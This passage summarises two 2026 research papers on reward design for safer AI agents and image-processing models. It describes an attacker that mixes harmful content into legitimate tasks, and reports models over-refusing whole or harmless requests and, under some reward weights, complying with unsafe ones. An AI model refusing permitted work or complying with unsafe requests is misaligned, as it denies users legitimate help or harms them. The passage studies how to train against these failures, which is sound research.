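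*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an agent against an attacker that creates tasks with harmful content mixed into legitimate requests. The agent earns the maximum reward only if it ignores or refuses the harmful part and completes the rest. Rewarding safety alone could teach the agent to reject the whole task, according to the paper.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains image-processing models to ask about unclear and possibly unsafe requests, subtracts points for refusing harmless ones. A reward for shorter conversations, borrowed from earlier methods, discouraged questions at risky moments, so the paper gives that term a small weight. When safety and avoiding needless refusal had nearly equal weights, the model swung between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. The final version gives safety a much larger weight.
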